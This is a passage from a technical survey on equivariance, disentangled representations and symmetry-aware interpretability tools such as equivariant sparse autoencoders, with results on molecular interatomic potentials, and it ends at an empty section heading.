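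*Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends the definition to such worlds. The actions in a world with something to consume form a *monoid*, which is like a group except that its members need not have inverses. The paper uses category theory to restate equivariance and disentanglement for any such algebra of actions, and *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) includes a similar generalisation. However, a designer can then no longer use the classification of irreps.

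### What still pictures cannot reveal

Many early methods tried to find the factors from unlabelled pictures alone. They assumed the factors are statistically independent and trained autoencoders to produce independent coordinates. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this cannot work in general.

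Suppose that two independent factors, say the position and size of an object, both follow the standard bell curve. A plot of many examples is a round cloud, and rotating it by 45° leaves its distribution unchanged. The new coordinates, (position + size)/√2 and (position − size)/√2, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws pictures from the new coordinates can produce the same pictures with the same probabilities as one that uses the old coordinates. Therefore, no method can determine from the pictures alone which pair of factors is the real one, even with unlimited data. Locatello and colleagues prove that any independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such recodings in which every new coordinate depends on every old factor.

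Their notion of disentanglement is stricter than the symmetry-based one because it concerns individual coordinates. After a 45° turn, position and size each still have their own direction, so the turned code would satisfy Higgins and colleagues' definition. The problem remains under that definition, though, because turning each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. Such a turn bends the directions into curves, so the resulting code satisfies neither definition.

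The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random starting points for each setting, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength of regularisation together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point.

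A user without labels also had no reliable way to pick out the good models. When the same measure was used on both datasets, settings chosen for their score on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on the other in only 59.3% of trials. Higher scores did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer examples, but Locatello and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

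### Learning from actions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that still pictures also lack information about what each action does. One object's colour could cycle from red to green to blue, and another's from red to blue to green. Both produce the same set of pictures, but the action "next hue" turns red to green in the first and red to blue in the second. An equivariant code has to reflect that difference, so the training data must include *transitions*, each made up of a picture, an action and the picture that follows.

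Transitions also address Locatello and colleagues' problem. If an action moves an object without changing its size, the pictures before and after show which differences are due to position alone. The action's label provides the information needed to separate the two factors. If the only available action moved the object and enlarged it at the same time, the data would favour the factor that combines position and size.

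Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained an autoencoder on transitions, giving it a four-dimensional code and one matrix for each of the actions left, right, up and down. They trained it both to reconstruct its pictures and to predict the next picture's code by multiplying the current code by the action's matrix. The learned matrices were close to rotations by 60°, with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴ from the ideal ones. An ordinary autoencoder with a four-dimensional code used only two of the dimensions.

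They had fixed in advance which 2 × 2 block each action could change. When they learned the whole matrices instead, the code was still linear, but changing one coordinate no longer moved the object along only one axis. That check is stricter than the definition, which allows any choice of axes, so a change of coordinates might still have separated the factors.

The practical benefit was small. A classifier had to identify the action between two successive codes. The linear code worked best for classifiers of limited size, and the nonlinear disentangled code worked best with little data. With a large enough classifier and enough data, every code allowed 100% accuracy.

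Later methods differ in how much of the structure the designer supplies. Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, make the code one or more angles and let the network learn how far each action turns them. In a corridor of seven cells whose ends are joined, the network learned steps of 2π/7, or one-seventh of a circle. The designer still has to specify that the code is circular and which angles each action leaves unchanged. *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2026) uses many angles, written as complex numbers of magnitude 1, and each action multiplies them by learned numbers of the same kind. By contrast, *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) trains the network to determine which components of a code a transformation changes.

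### Keeping rotation in a self-supervised code

*Self-supervised learning* trains an image network without labels, typically by comparing two transformed views of the same picture. Invariant methods push the codes of the two views together, which discards information about how the views differ. Equivariant methods train the network to predict one view's code from the other's, given how the views differ.

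Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari (2025), in *seq-JEPA*, feed a network a short sequence of views together with the transformations between them, and train it to predict the code of the next view. The codes of single views keep the orientation of the object, while a summary of the whole sequence mostly loses it. They tested this on 3DIEBench, a collection of rendered objects in varying orientations and lighting. One test was to classify the object, and the other was to predict the rotation between two views from their codes (an R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average):

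| Method | Type | Classification accuracy | Rotation R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | invariant | 82.90% | 0.12 |
| SimCLR | invariant | 81.13% | 0.35 |
| SEN | equivariant | 83.43% | 0.35 |
| SIE | equivariant | 77.49% | 0.58 |
| ContextSSL | equivariant | 80.40% | 0.74 |
| seq-JEPA, one view | both | 84.08% | 0.65 |
| seq-JEPA, three views in training, five in testing | both | 87.41% | 0.71 |
| seq-JEPA without the transformations | – | 86.05% | 0.29 |

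Withholding the transformations hardly affected classification but cut the rotation score by more than half, which supports the argument that actions matter. Part of seq-JEPA's lead in classification comes from using five views of an object, though it also did well with one.

Other designs also recover rotation. On a version of the benchmark that adds shifts, *EquiCaps* (2025) reports an R² within 0.02 of that of a network trained with rotation labels. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) added the reconstruction of transformed images to the training of iBOT, an existing method, and iBOT's score for predicting rotation rose from 0.238 to 0.937.

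These scores show only that a code contains the rotation, and the symmetry-based definition requires much more. Ghaemi and colleagues call a code equivariant if some function turns the code of one view into the code of the next. Any code that loses no information meets this definition, including a plain copy of the pixels. None of the scores shows that the function is a matrix, that the matrices form a group representation, or that rotation has its own subspace.

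### World models

A *world model* predicts what an agent will observe after an action, so researchers can test it directly for group structure. *World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests for models that generate video of a moving camera's view. Standing still should leave the view unchanged, a movement and its reverse should cancel, and two routes that amount to the same movement should end in the same place. The paper estimates the camera's position from the generated frames and reports that NWM, a leading model, failed all three tests although its videos looked convincing.

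Wang and colleagues report that adding a penalty for such failures during training reduced them without making the videos look worse. The penalty applies to the model's internal codes because decoding every frame during training would take too much memory. The third test is only approximate when the camera turns, because it treats two routes as equal if their steps add up to the same totals. Walking a metre and then turning left has the same totals as turning left and then walking a metre, but the two routes end in different places.

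In these tests the actions themselves form the group. A world model can also be equivariant to transformations of the whole scene, including the action. If E encodes an observation x as z, and f predicts the next code after action a, *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) requires

E(gx) = ρ(g)E(x) and f(ρ(g)z, σ(g)a) = ρ(g)f(z, a),

where σ(g) transforms the action. If a table and the push that a robot gives to a cup on it both turn by 90°, the predicted code changes by the matrix for a 90° turn. The first equation held to within rounding error for built-in rotations of flat pictures, and to about one part in 10,000 for three-dimensional point clouds. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's memory, with shifts of a two-dimensional map as the group.

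*MIRROR* (2026) looks for symmetries of this kind in recordings of robots. It learns separate encoders for camera images and actions, but fixes in advance the matrices that act on the two codes. The encoders therefore learn coordinates in which a complicated change in pixels corresponds to multiplying by a simple matrix.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), by contrast, prescribes no group. It trains a network to predict the next code from an action and to recover the action from two successive codes. In a simple world of moving dots, actions came to act roughly as shifts of the code. The code used as many dimensions as there were ways for the agent to move things (2, 4 or 6), even when another dot was moving at random. A code learned this way can thus leave out things that the agent doesn't control, even if they matter to someone who wants to know what the network represents.

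### Reading a disentangled code

On the cyclic grid, four labelled pictures, one for each hue and all with the object in the same cell, are enough to fit a rule that reads hue from the six-number code. Moving the object never changes the last pair of numbers, so the same rule works in all 16 cells. This fails for the recoded version, where a rule fitted in column 0 gives the previous hue for every object in column 1. Disentanglement also makes it possible to change the hue without changing anything else, by multiplying the last pair by Q.

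The definition guarantees that some plane rotates when the hue changes, however, without specifying which plane it is or which angle corresponds to red. Methods that search for single directions might also split the plane among several features. One such method is the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Finding the plane requires examples in which only the hue changes, and choosing those examples requires some prior idea of what the factors are.

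A code can satisfy the definition without containing any information. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that a network that gives every state the same vector is linearly disentangled with respect to every product, because no transformation changes its output. The definition is therefore useful only with a check that the code retains the information, such as reconstructing the picture from it. Satisfying the definition also doesn't guarantee that later layers use the code, just as a circular arrangement of the months in a language model doesn't guarantee that the model computes with it.

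## Whether built-in symmetry makes a network easier to interpret

Interpreting a network means working out what its internal features encode and how later layers use them. A disentangled code gives each factor its own subspace, but its definition doesn't specify which subspace encodes colour. An equivariant architecture provides more information, because its designer chooses how every feature transforms. The argument that this makes a network easier to interpret has three steps:

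1. Every internal feature of an equivariant network has a known type, such as scalar or vector.
2. The type determines how the feature changes when the input is transformed.
3. Knowing how a feature changes makes it easier to find out what the feature encodes.

The first two steps hold by construction. The third is a claim about analysts and their tools, so it needs evidence.

### Types that are designed and types that are learned

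*Equivariant Neural Prediction of the Stokes Resistance Tensors for Arbitrary Microparticle Shapes* (2026) describes a network that predicts how a slow, viscous fluid resists the motion of a microscopic particle. Its hidden features are of 12 types, one for each combination of tensor order (0 to 5) and parity. There are 80 channels of order 0, 60 of order 1 and 78 of higher orders, which together hold 774 numbers. The network's design determines how all of these numbers change when the particle rotates, so this is known before training starts.

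Unconstrained networks can have types too. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that is equivariant from input to output must be equivariant in every layer. The main condition is that the network is *identifiable*, meaning that two settings of its weights compute the same function only if they differ by changes of internal coordinates, which each following layer undoes.

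Suppose such a network is equivariant to quarter-turns. Turning the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights, and a matching change in the last layer's weights turns the output back. The changed network therefore computes the same function as the original. Because the network is identifiable, the two sets of weights can differ only by changes of coordinates inside the network. These coordinate changes show how each layer's features transform under a quarter-turn.

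If the network uses pointwise nonlinear functions, the coordinate changes often only reorder and rescale the neurons. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then moves activity from one neuron to another, as with the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

The theorem concerns exact equivariance, which trained networks only approximate, and does not account for inactive neurons. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for several nonlinear functions, but not in general for ReLU. The proof doesn't cover architectures such as Deep Sets, whose layers are already constrained. The theorem shows that types exist, but an analyst still has to find them.

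Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, worked out what equivariance requires of a transformer's attention heads. Each head has one matrix that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. If the first matrix is different for every head and no head's second matrix is zero, the layer is equivariant exactly when each transformation permutes the heads, turning both matrices of each head into those of the same or another head. Under quarter-turns, a head can be equivariant by itself or belong to a set of two or four heads that exchange roles. Under rotations in space, every head must be equivariant by itself.

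This structure has also appeared in networks that were not built to have it. For example, one network was trained to add modulo 24 while its attention layer was pushed towards equivariance. The first matrices of different heads came to form an orbit of 12.

The designer of an equivariant attention layer has to choose one arrangement of its heads in advance. For eight heads and the eight symmetries of a square, Ông and Bökman prove that the number of separate families of solutions grows at least as fast as C⁶⁴, where C is the number of copies of a basic eight-dimensional feature in each token. An analyst knows how the heads are related, but the layer cannot represent some equivariant functions that an unconstrained layer of the same size could.

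Analysts can also sort a trained network's features by type, as Domina and colleagues did for PET. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to the features that enter the last layer of an unconstrained model, 1,024 for atoms and 512 for pairs of atoms. Built-in symmetry provides exact types without extra work, whereas the types in an unconstrained network are approximate and a single feature can mix several.

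### What a type doesn't reveal

A feature's type describes how the feature changes when a symmetry transforms the input, but most questions about meaning concern how the feature differs between inputs that no symmetry relates. For example, knowing that a feature at the oxygen atom of a water molecule is a vector doesn't tell us whether it encodes a force or the direction of the hydrogens. The type does rule out some meanings, since a scalar cannot encode a direction.

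It excludes fewer than one might expect, because the length of a vector is itself a scalar. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) demonstrates this with a trained equivariant network that has 32 scalar, 16 vector and 8 order-2 channels. The paper tried to predict three properties of molecules from each kind of feature, using only the squared lengths of the channels. All three properties are scalars, but the R² values show that the vectors and order-2 features contained much of the same information:

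| Property | Scalars | Vectors | Order 2 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two electron energy levels | 0.944 | 0.625 | 0.413 | 0.948 |
| Polarisability | 0.974 | 0.772 | 0.751 | 0.983 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.758 | 0.996 |

The scalars may have done best partly because there are more of them. The paper, which proposes a rival method, also reports that the exact division of information depends on the random starting weights and the length of training.

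*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) made a more even comparison using MACE, which had 128 scalar and 128 vector channels. The scalars predicted the energy gap better, with an R² of 0.76 compared with 0.34 for the lengths of the vectors. The vectors were better at predicting the dipole moment, which measures how far positive and negative charge are separated, with an R² of 0.59 compared with 0.38 for the scalars. This fits the argument for interpretability, because a dipole moment is a vector. But ViSNet, which also has scalar and vector features, did not show the same pattern, so having both types of feature is not enough to sort information this way. Steier suggests that tensor products may matter, since MACE uses them and ViSNet doesn't.

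### Mixing within a type

By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear layer mixes only channels of the same type. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes such a layer as one learned matrix for each order and parity.

Sixty-four channels of three-dimensional vectors have 192 components, so an unconstrained linear layer that maps them to 64 new vectors has 192² = 36,864 weights. An equivariant layer has 64² = 4,096. The constraint removes eight-ninths of the weights, but the rest can form any 64 × 64 matrix. If one layer multiplies the channels by an invertible matrix A and the next multiplies them by A⁻¹, the result is unchanged. The linear layers alone therefore don't make any channel more meaningful than a mixture of channels.

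Suppose two vector features have the values u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 2, 0). A network could store them in separate channels, or store u + v = (1, 2, 0) and u − v = (1, −2, 0). After a quarter-turn about the z-axis, the mixed channels become (−2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Both rotate as vectors should, so we can't tell from their type that each is a mixture.

A nonlinear function can limit this freedom. For example, a norm nonlinearity might multiply each vector by its length minus 1.5, or by zero if that is negative. Applied to separate channels, it removes u, whose length is 1, and shrinks v to (0, 1, 0). Applied to the mixed channels, both of length 2.24, it multiplies each by 0.74, so both still contain u. The choice of channels therefore affects what the network computes. A gated nonlinearity has the same effect if each vector channel has its own gate, but channels that share a gate can still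 mix freely.

Other networks have few nonlinear functions of this kind. According to *A Study on the Fine-Tuning Performance of Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials (U-MLIPs)* (2025), MACE uses them only to process distances and in its final readout. Between those steps, whether its channels can mix depends on how the network multiplies features. Multiplying features within each channel singles out the individual channels, but multiplying all pairs with freely learned weights does not.

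Even when the nonlinear function singles out channels, each channel may not have a single meaning. Neurons in ordinary networks have pointwise nonlinear functions, yet they often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Symmetry allows superposition among features of the same type. For example, two vector channels can hold three vector features a, b and c if the first channel stores a − 0.5b − 0.5c and the second stores 0.87b − 0.87c. If only a is active and equals (0, 0, 2), the first channel contains (0, 0, 2) and the second contains zero. To read out b, the network multiplies the first channel by −0.5 and the second by 0.87 and adds the results, which gives (0, 0, −1) instead of zero. This interference is harmless if few features are active at once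 and a norm nonlinearity removes short vectors.

The types still narrow the analyst's search. An equivariant linear rule that reads one vector from 64 vector channels has 64 coefficients, while an unconstrained linear rule has 3 × 192 = 576. The equivariant rule also cannot treat a scalar as a vector or a vector as a scalar. These counts follow from the mathematics, and they support a weaker version of the third step, in which the analyst has fewer candidates to examine but still needs a way to separate features of the same type.

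### Sparse autoencoders on symmetric data

The standard tool for separating features in superposition is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions d_i, most of which have a coefficient of zero for any given input. In the version that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives, the coefficients and the reconstruction are

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i) and x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x)d_i.

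Training adjusts the directions d_i, the encoder weights w_i and the constants so that x̂ is close to x and few coefficients are active. An SAE usually has many more directions than x has dimensions. Some versions enforce sparsity with a penalty, while others keep only the K largest coefficients. After training, an analyst looks for a meaning in each direction, usually by examining the inputs that activate it most.

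Different sets of directions can fit the same activations equally well, and symmetry makes this worse. Suppose a network represents an L-shaped object by the activations (3, 0, 0, 0), and rotating the picture by 90 degrees moves the 3 to the next position. The object produces four different activation vectors as it turns, so an ordinary SAE needs four directions for one shape. With too few directions, it learns compromise directions that match no real feature.

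An equivariant network can have the same problem. A single vector feature can point anywhere in space, and an SAE that isn't designed to account for the feature's type may split it into many directions. Built-in symmetry therefore helps an SAE only if the SAE accounts for feature types.

### An equivariant sparse autoencoder

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to symmetric data. If the activations ψ(x) are a sparse sum of feature directions D_i with strengths z_i(x), then in their version transforming the input leaves the strengths unchanged and transforms the directions:

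ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) ρ(g)D_i.

For the L-shape, the strength stays at 3, and the shift matrix S moves the direction from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). One direction and one matrix are enough for all four orientations.

Their method trains these two parts separately. The first is an SAE with an encoder E and a decoder D, trained to give the same features for all versions of an input. Erdogan and Lucic compare three ways to do this, where x is the version of the input in a chosen standard pose:

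- The *canonical* loss, ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖², makes the SAE reconstruct the activations for the standard pose from those for any other pose.
- The *latent* loss adds λ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖² to the ordinary reconstruction error, which penalises differences between the features.
- The *output* loss instead adds λ‖D(E(ψ(x))) − D(E(ψ(gx)))‖², which penalises differences between the reconstructions.

The second part is a matrix M that describes how the network's activations change when the input rotates. It is learned by minimising ‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖², averaged over the number of turns p. Groups that include reflections need a second matrix. Erdogan and Lucic point out that these matrices would not need to be learned for an equivariant network, because its design already specifies them. However, none of the networks in their experiments has built-in rotational symmetry, so their results concern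 the benefit of symmetry in the interpreting tool, not in the network.

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the SAEs on synthetic 16-dimensional activations with known features. They varied the number of features from 8, which fit without overlapping, to 32, which must overlap. As the number grew, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions and detected active features better than ordinary SAEs, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. They suggest that ordinary SAEs learn directions that help reconstruct many unrelated inputs but match no true feature.

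The task remained hard. When each feature's standard pose was chosen at random and there were 32 true features, a detector that used only the best single SAE feature had an F1 score between 0.29 and 0.45.

### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

Erdogan and Lucic then studied five trained networks. Three processed simple pictures with a shape in each quadrant, one classified galaxies, and one had learned from images of blood cells. Before looking for features, they tested whether a single matrix could predict how the activations change under quarter-turns. The comparison is with a prediction that the activations don't change at all:

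| Network | Images | R² if nothing changes | R² with a learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
| Fully connected autoencoder | shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer | shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| ConvNeXt | galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| DinoBloom, a vision transformer | blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

Quarter-turns changed the convolutional autoencoder's activations a great deal, and the matrix accounted for almost all of the change. The vision transformer's activations were nearly invariant to quarter-turns, so there was little change to explain. This test is stricter than the equivariance score in SEIS because the powers of one matrix have to account for all the turns. Here too, a high score need not come from learning, since the raw pixels would score a perfect 1.

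To compare how useful the features were, Erdogan and Lucic trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a known property of the picture from an SAE's output. For the shapes they used 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a particular shape or contains it in a particular orientation. The table gives average F1 scores for quarter-turns when each SAE could use up to eight features per picture. The probes received activations rebuilt from only the one or 16 features that best separated the two answers:

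| Question | Features used | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE, four times as wide | Best equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 1 | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.465 |
| Is the shape present? | 16 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 1 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.465 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 16 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.891 |

The equivariant SAE's large lead on orientation should be read with caution. Its features are trained to be the same in every orientation, so they should contain little information about it. The rebuilt activations get their orientation from the matrix M, which has to be applied the right number of times. The experimenters knew this number because they had turned the pictures themselves, so the probes' input appears to have included part of the answer. Questions about whether a shape is present are a fairer test, and on these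 the lead is smaller but consistent. The wide ordinary SAE did better in one other case, scoring 0.639 compared with 0.599 on questions about a shape's position when reflections were included.

The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this difficulty, because the four galaxy classes and 18 cell types don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the SAE features. Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs' features were again the most accurate. On galaxies, they matched probes trained on the network's own activations once they could use enough features. The canonical and output losses worked best for galaxies, and the latent loss worked best for blood cells.

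Although the equivariant SAEs had better features, they had larger reconstruction errors than ordinary SAEs on galaxies, blood cells and the vision transformer for shapes. On the two shape autoencoders, they had smaller errors than ordinary SAEs of the same size. Of the three losses used on galaxies, the one with the worst probe results had the lowest reconstruction error. Researchers who choose an SAE by reconstruction error alone could therefore choose the less useful one.

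The experiments with real networks covered only two symmetry groups, the four rotations of a square and the full set of eight rotations and reflections. Larger or continuous groups remain future work. Probing also measures whether a classifier can use the features, not whether a person can understand them. Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that probes on a network's own activations often do better than probes on any SAE, but this doesn't make the raw activations easier to interpret.

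### Group crosscoders

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) had already adapted SAEs to symmetry in a different way. A *group crosscoder* takes a network's activations for one picture and predicts its activations for every transformed copy, so each feature has a separate direction, called a block, for each transformation. Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a flip, so each feature had 32 blocks.

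Comparing the blocks of a feature shows its symmetry. In InceptionV1, the blocks of a line-detecting feature matched after a half-turn, because a line rotated by 180° looks the same. Those of a curve-detecting feature matched only after a full turn. Rearranging the blocks shows whether two features are rotated or reflected copies of each other. When Gorton grouped features this way, the clusters largely corresponded to families that researchers had identified by hand, such as curves, or divots and corners.

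The evidence is mostly visual and consists of a two-dimensional map of the features and a few examples. An ordinary SAE gave less distinct families of features, but Gorton mapped its features by plain similarity, without allowing for rotations and reflections. Some of the difference may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the features.

The crosscoder doesn't require one matrix to describe how all activations change, so it could also suit networks where no single matrix does. However, its dictionary grows with the size of the group. The equivariant SAE needs only one or two matrices however many transformations there are, and it recovered and detected features better than the crosscoder on the invented activations.

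### Interpretability as an equivariance

All these experiments need some measure of interpretability, and researchers don't agree on one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first describing that interpretation.

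Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition that itself has the form of an equivariance. Let m be the model, h a person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's inputs and outputs into terms the person understands. The model is interpretable to that person if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

They call this *inference equivariance*. In their example, a model classifies a digit, 0 or 1, as even or odd. Its input is two numbers that record whether the digit is a one and whether it is red. For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person can instead translate the input as "not a one, not red" and conclude that the digit is even, which matches the model's answer. If the answers match for every input, the person can predict all of the model's outputs.

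The equation resembles f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), but it relates a model to a person, whereas the equation in geometric deep learning has the same network on both sides. The translation also need not have an inverse, unlike g, which belongs to a group of transformations of the input. A network can therefore be exactly equivariant to rotation even if no one can predict its output for a single molecule.

The definition is also easy to satisfy in unhelpful ways. Barbiero and colleagues observe that every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable person and translation. If τ translated every output as "some answer", the two routes would always agree. Checking the equation directly is impractical too, since a picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. (The paper states that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is about 10³⁰, far fewer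 than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, but still far too many to check.)

Built-in symmetry slightly reduces the checking. If the model and the person are both invariant to quarter-turns, it is enough to check one picture per orbit, which still leaves about 3 × 10²⁹ pictures. Barbiero and colleagues get a much larger reduction by requiring the model to compress its input into a few concepts that it shares with the person.

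A later position paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), calls the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)". It adds three conditions: the model should keep only the information its task requires, its concepts should mean what people mean by them, and its computation should have a form that the user can reason about. For example, a student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot interpret a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but a researcher who knows more kinds of functions may be able to.

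They argue that sparse autoencoders fail this last condition when the mappings between concepts, or from concepts to answers, are arbitrary. But they count *monotonicity*, meaning that increasing a risk factor never lowers the predicted risk, as structure that doctors can rely on. Equivariance could count in the same way for a chemist who expects forces to rotate with the molecule, though it would explain only part of the network's computation.

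The framework makes explicit that a model's interpretability depends on the user and the purpose. But it assumes that the set of functions a user can reason about is already known, and finding that set is much of the difficulty in practice.

### Comparing trained networks

No published study appears to have trained an equivariant and an unconstrained network on the same task and compared how well people or interpretability tools could explain them. Steier's study of molecular networks comes closest. It tests how easily a linear probe can extract information about a molecule's geometry from ten models' internal representations.

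Many properties of a molecule depend strongly on which elements it contains, so a probe can succeed without using the geometry. Steier therefore removed everything in the activations that a linear rule could predict from the composition, and probed what was left for the energy gap. As a check, he compared pairs of molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A probe on the remaining activations identified the molecule with the larger gap with up to 94.6% accuracy, while one based on composition did no better than guessing.

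The R² of the probes ranged from 0.081 to 0.533. The highest and the lowest scores both came from equivariant networks, PaiNN and MACE. What mattered most was the property each network had learned to predict:

| Network | Equivariant features? | Trained to predict | R² for the energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | yes | energy gap | 0.53 |
| PaiNN | yes | energy | 0.31 |
| MACE | yes | energy gap | 0.44 |
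| MACE | yes | energy | 0.08 |
| MACE, trained on a much larger dataset | yes | energy and forces | 0.36 |
| ANI-2x | no, invariant only | energy | 0.33 |

Changing the training task lowered PaiNN's score by 0.22 and MACE's by 0.36, although the architectures stayed the same. ANI-2x, whose hand-designed inputs are invariant to rotation, scored higher than both equivariant networks trained to predict energy on the smaller dataset. An equivariant architecture therefore didn't ensure that geometric information was easy to find.

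The choice of probe mattered too. After Steier removed the linear information about composition, a nonlinear probe still predicted the average mass of a molecule's atoms with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95. A sufficiently powerful probe can recover information that is hard to read from the features, so its success is weak evidence of interpretability.

The study doesn't settle how equivariant networks compare with unconstrained ones, because its three models without equivariant features (SchNet, DimeNet++ and ANI-2x) are all invariant to rotation by design and didn't have to learn the symmetry. It would be better to compare PET with the equivariant potentials it matches in accuracy. An experimenter could show people examples of when individual features in each model are active, then ask them to predict when those features will be active on molecules that aren't rotated copies of the examples.

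## Whether built-in symmetry makes behaviour easier to predict

Users who can predict what a model will do may not need to know what its features encode. If a model is exactly equivariant, its output for one input determines its outputs over that input's whole orbit. How much this helps depends on how far apart the inputs of interest are and which failures matter to the user.

### What one output determines

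If the true function F has the same symmetry, the model's error for a rotated molecule is

f(gx) − F(gx) = ρ(g)[f(x) − F(x)].

Rotations don't change lengths, so an equivariant potential's error has the same size in every orientation. If the potential predicts a force of 2.3 units between two atoms on the x-axis and the true force is 2, it will be off by 0.3 along every other axis too. One test therefore measures the size of the error for all orientations. Equivariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a potential that predicts zero energy and zero force for everything is exactly equivariant and almost always wrong.

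Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, adapted a language model so that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question cannot affect its answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a version with two billion parameters answered 57.8% correctly in every order, and therefore got the other 42.2% wrong in every order.

The guarantee also doesn't relate a model's predictions on one orbit to its predictions on another. Two atoms have six coordinates, but because shifts and rotations don't change the energy, only the distance between the atoms matters. An equivariant model's energy can be any function of that distance, so its value at 1.0 ångström implies nothing about its value at 1.1. A molecule of 27 atoms has 81 coordinates, and shifts and rotations account for only six. The other 75 describe the molecule's shape, and how predictions vary with shape depends on the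 training data and the rest of the architecture.

At each step, a molecular simulation computes new positions and velocities from the old ones and the forces. If someone rotates the starting positions and velocities, the forces rotate with them, and so does the whole simulated path, apart from differences caused by rounding errors and any random numbers in the simulation. But we can't predict from this whether the molecule will stay in one piece.

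### Testing 64 potentials against exact laws

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) argue in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* that errors on test structures have become too small to predict how a potential behaves in simulation. They tested 64 pretrained potentials for 14 properties that the true energy has exactly, so they needed no quantum calculations for comparison. The properties include symmetries, agreement between energy and forces, statistical laws of thermal equilibrium, and smoothness.

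Each test measures a deviation d from the exact law and converts it into a score, exp(−d/λ). A potential with no deviation scores 1, and one with a deviation of λ scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the individual scores. It ranged from 0.95 for a version of MACE to 0.01 for ORB-v2, although all 64 potentials have small reported errors.

For the rotation test, Hänseroth and Dreßler turned a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and compared the energies and forces. They repeated this for ten chemical elements. The MACE, NequIP and SevenNet families, which have rotational symmetry built in, scored above 0.98, and the unconstrained PET and ORB models scored close to zero. The table also includes a test of mirror symmetry:

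| Potential | Rotation built in? | Rotation score | Mirror score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | yes | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| DPA-4-Pro | yes | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| PET-OAM-XL | no | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| EquiformerV2-31M-OAM | yes | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ORB-v2 | no | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

EquiformerV2 scored almost as low as the unconstrained models, even though it has steerable features. This may be because, like eSCN, it processes features sampled at points on a sphere.

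### What a score near zero means

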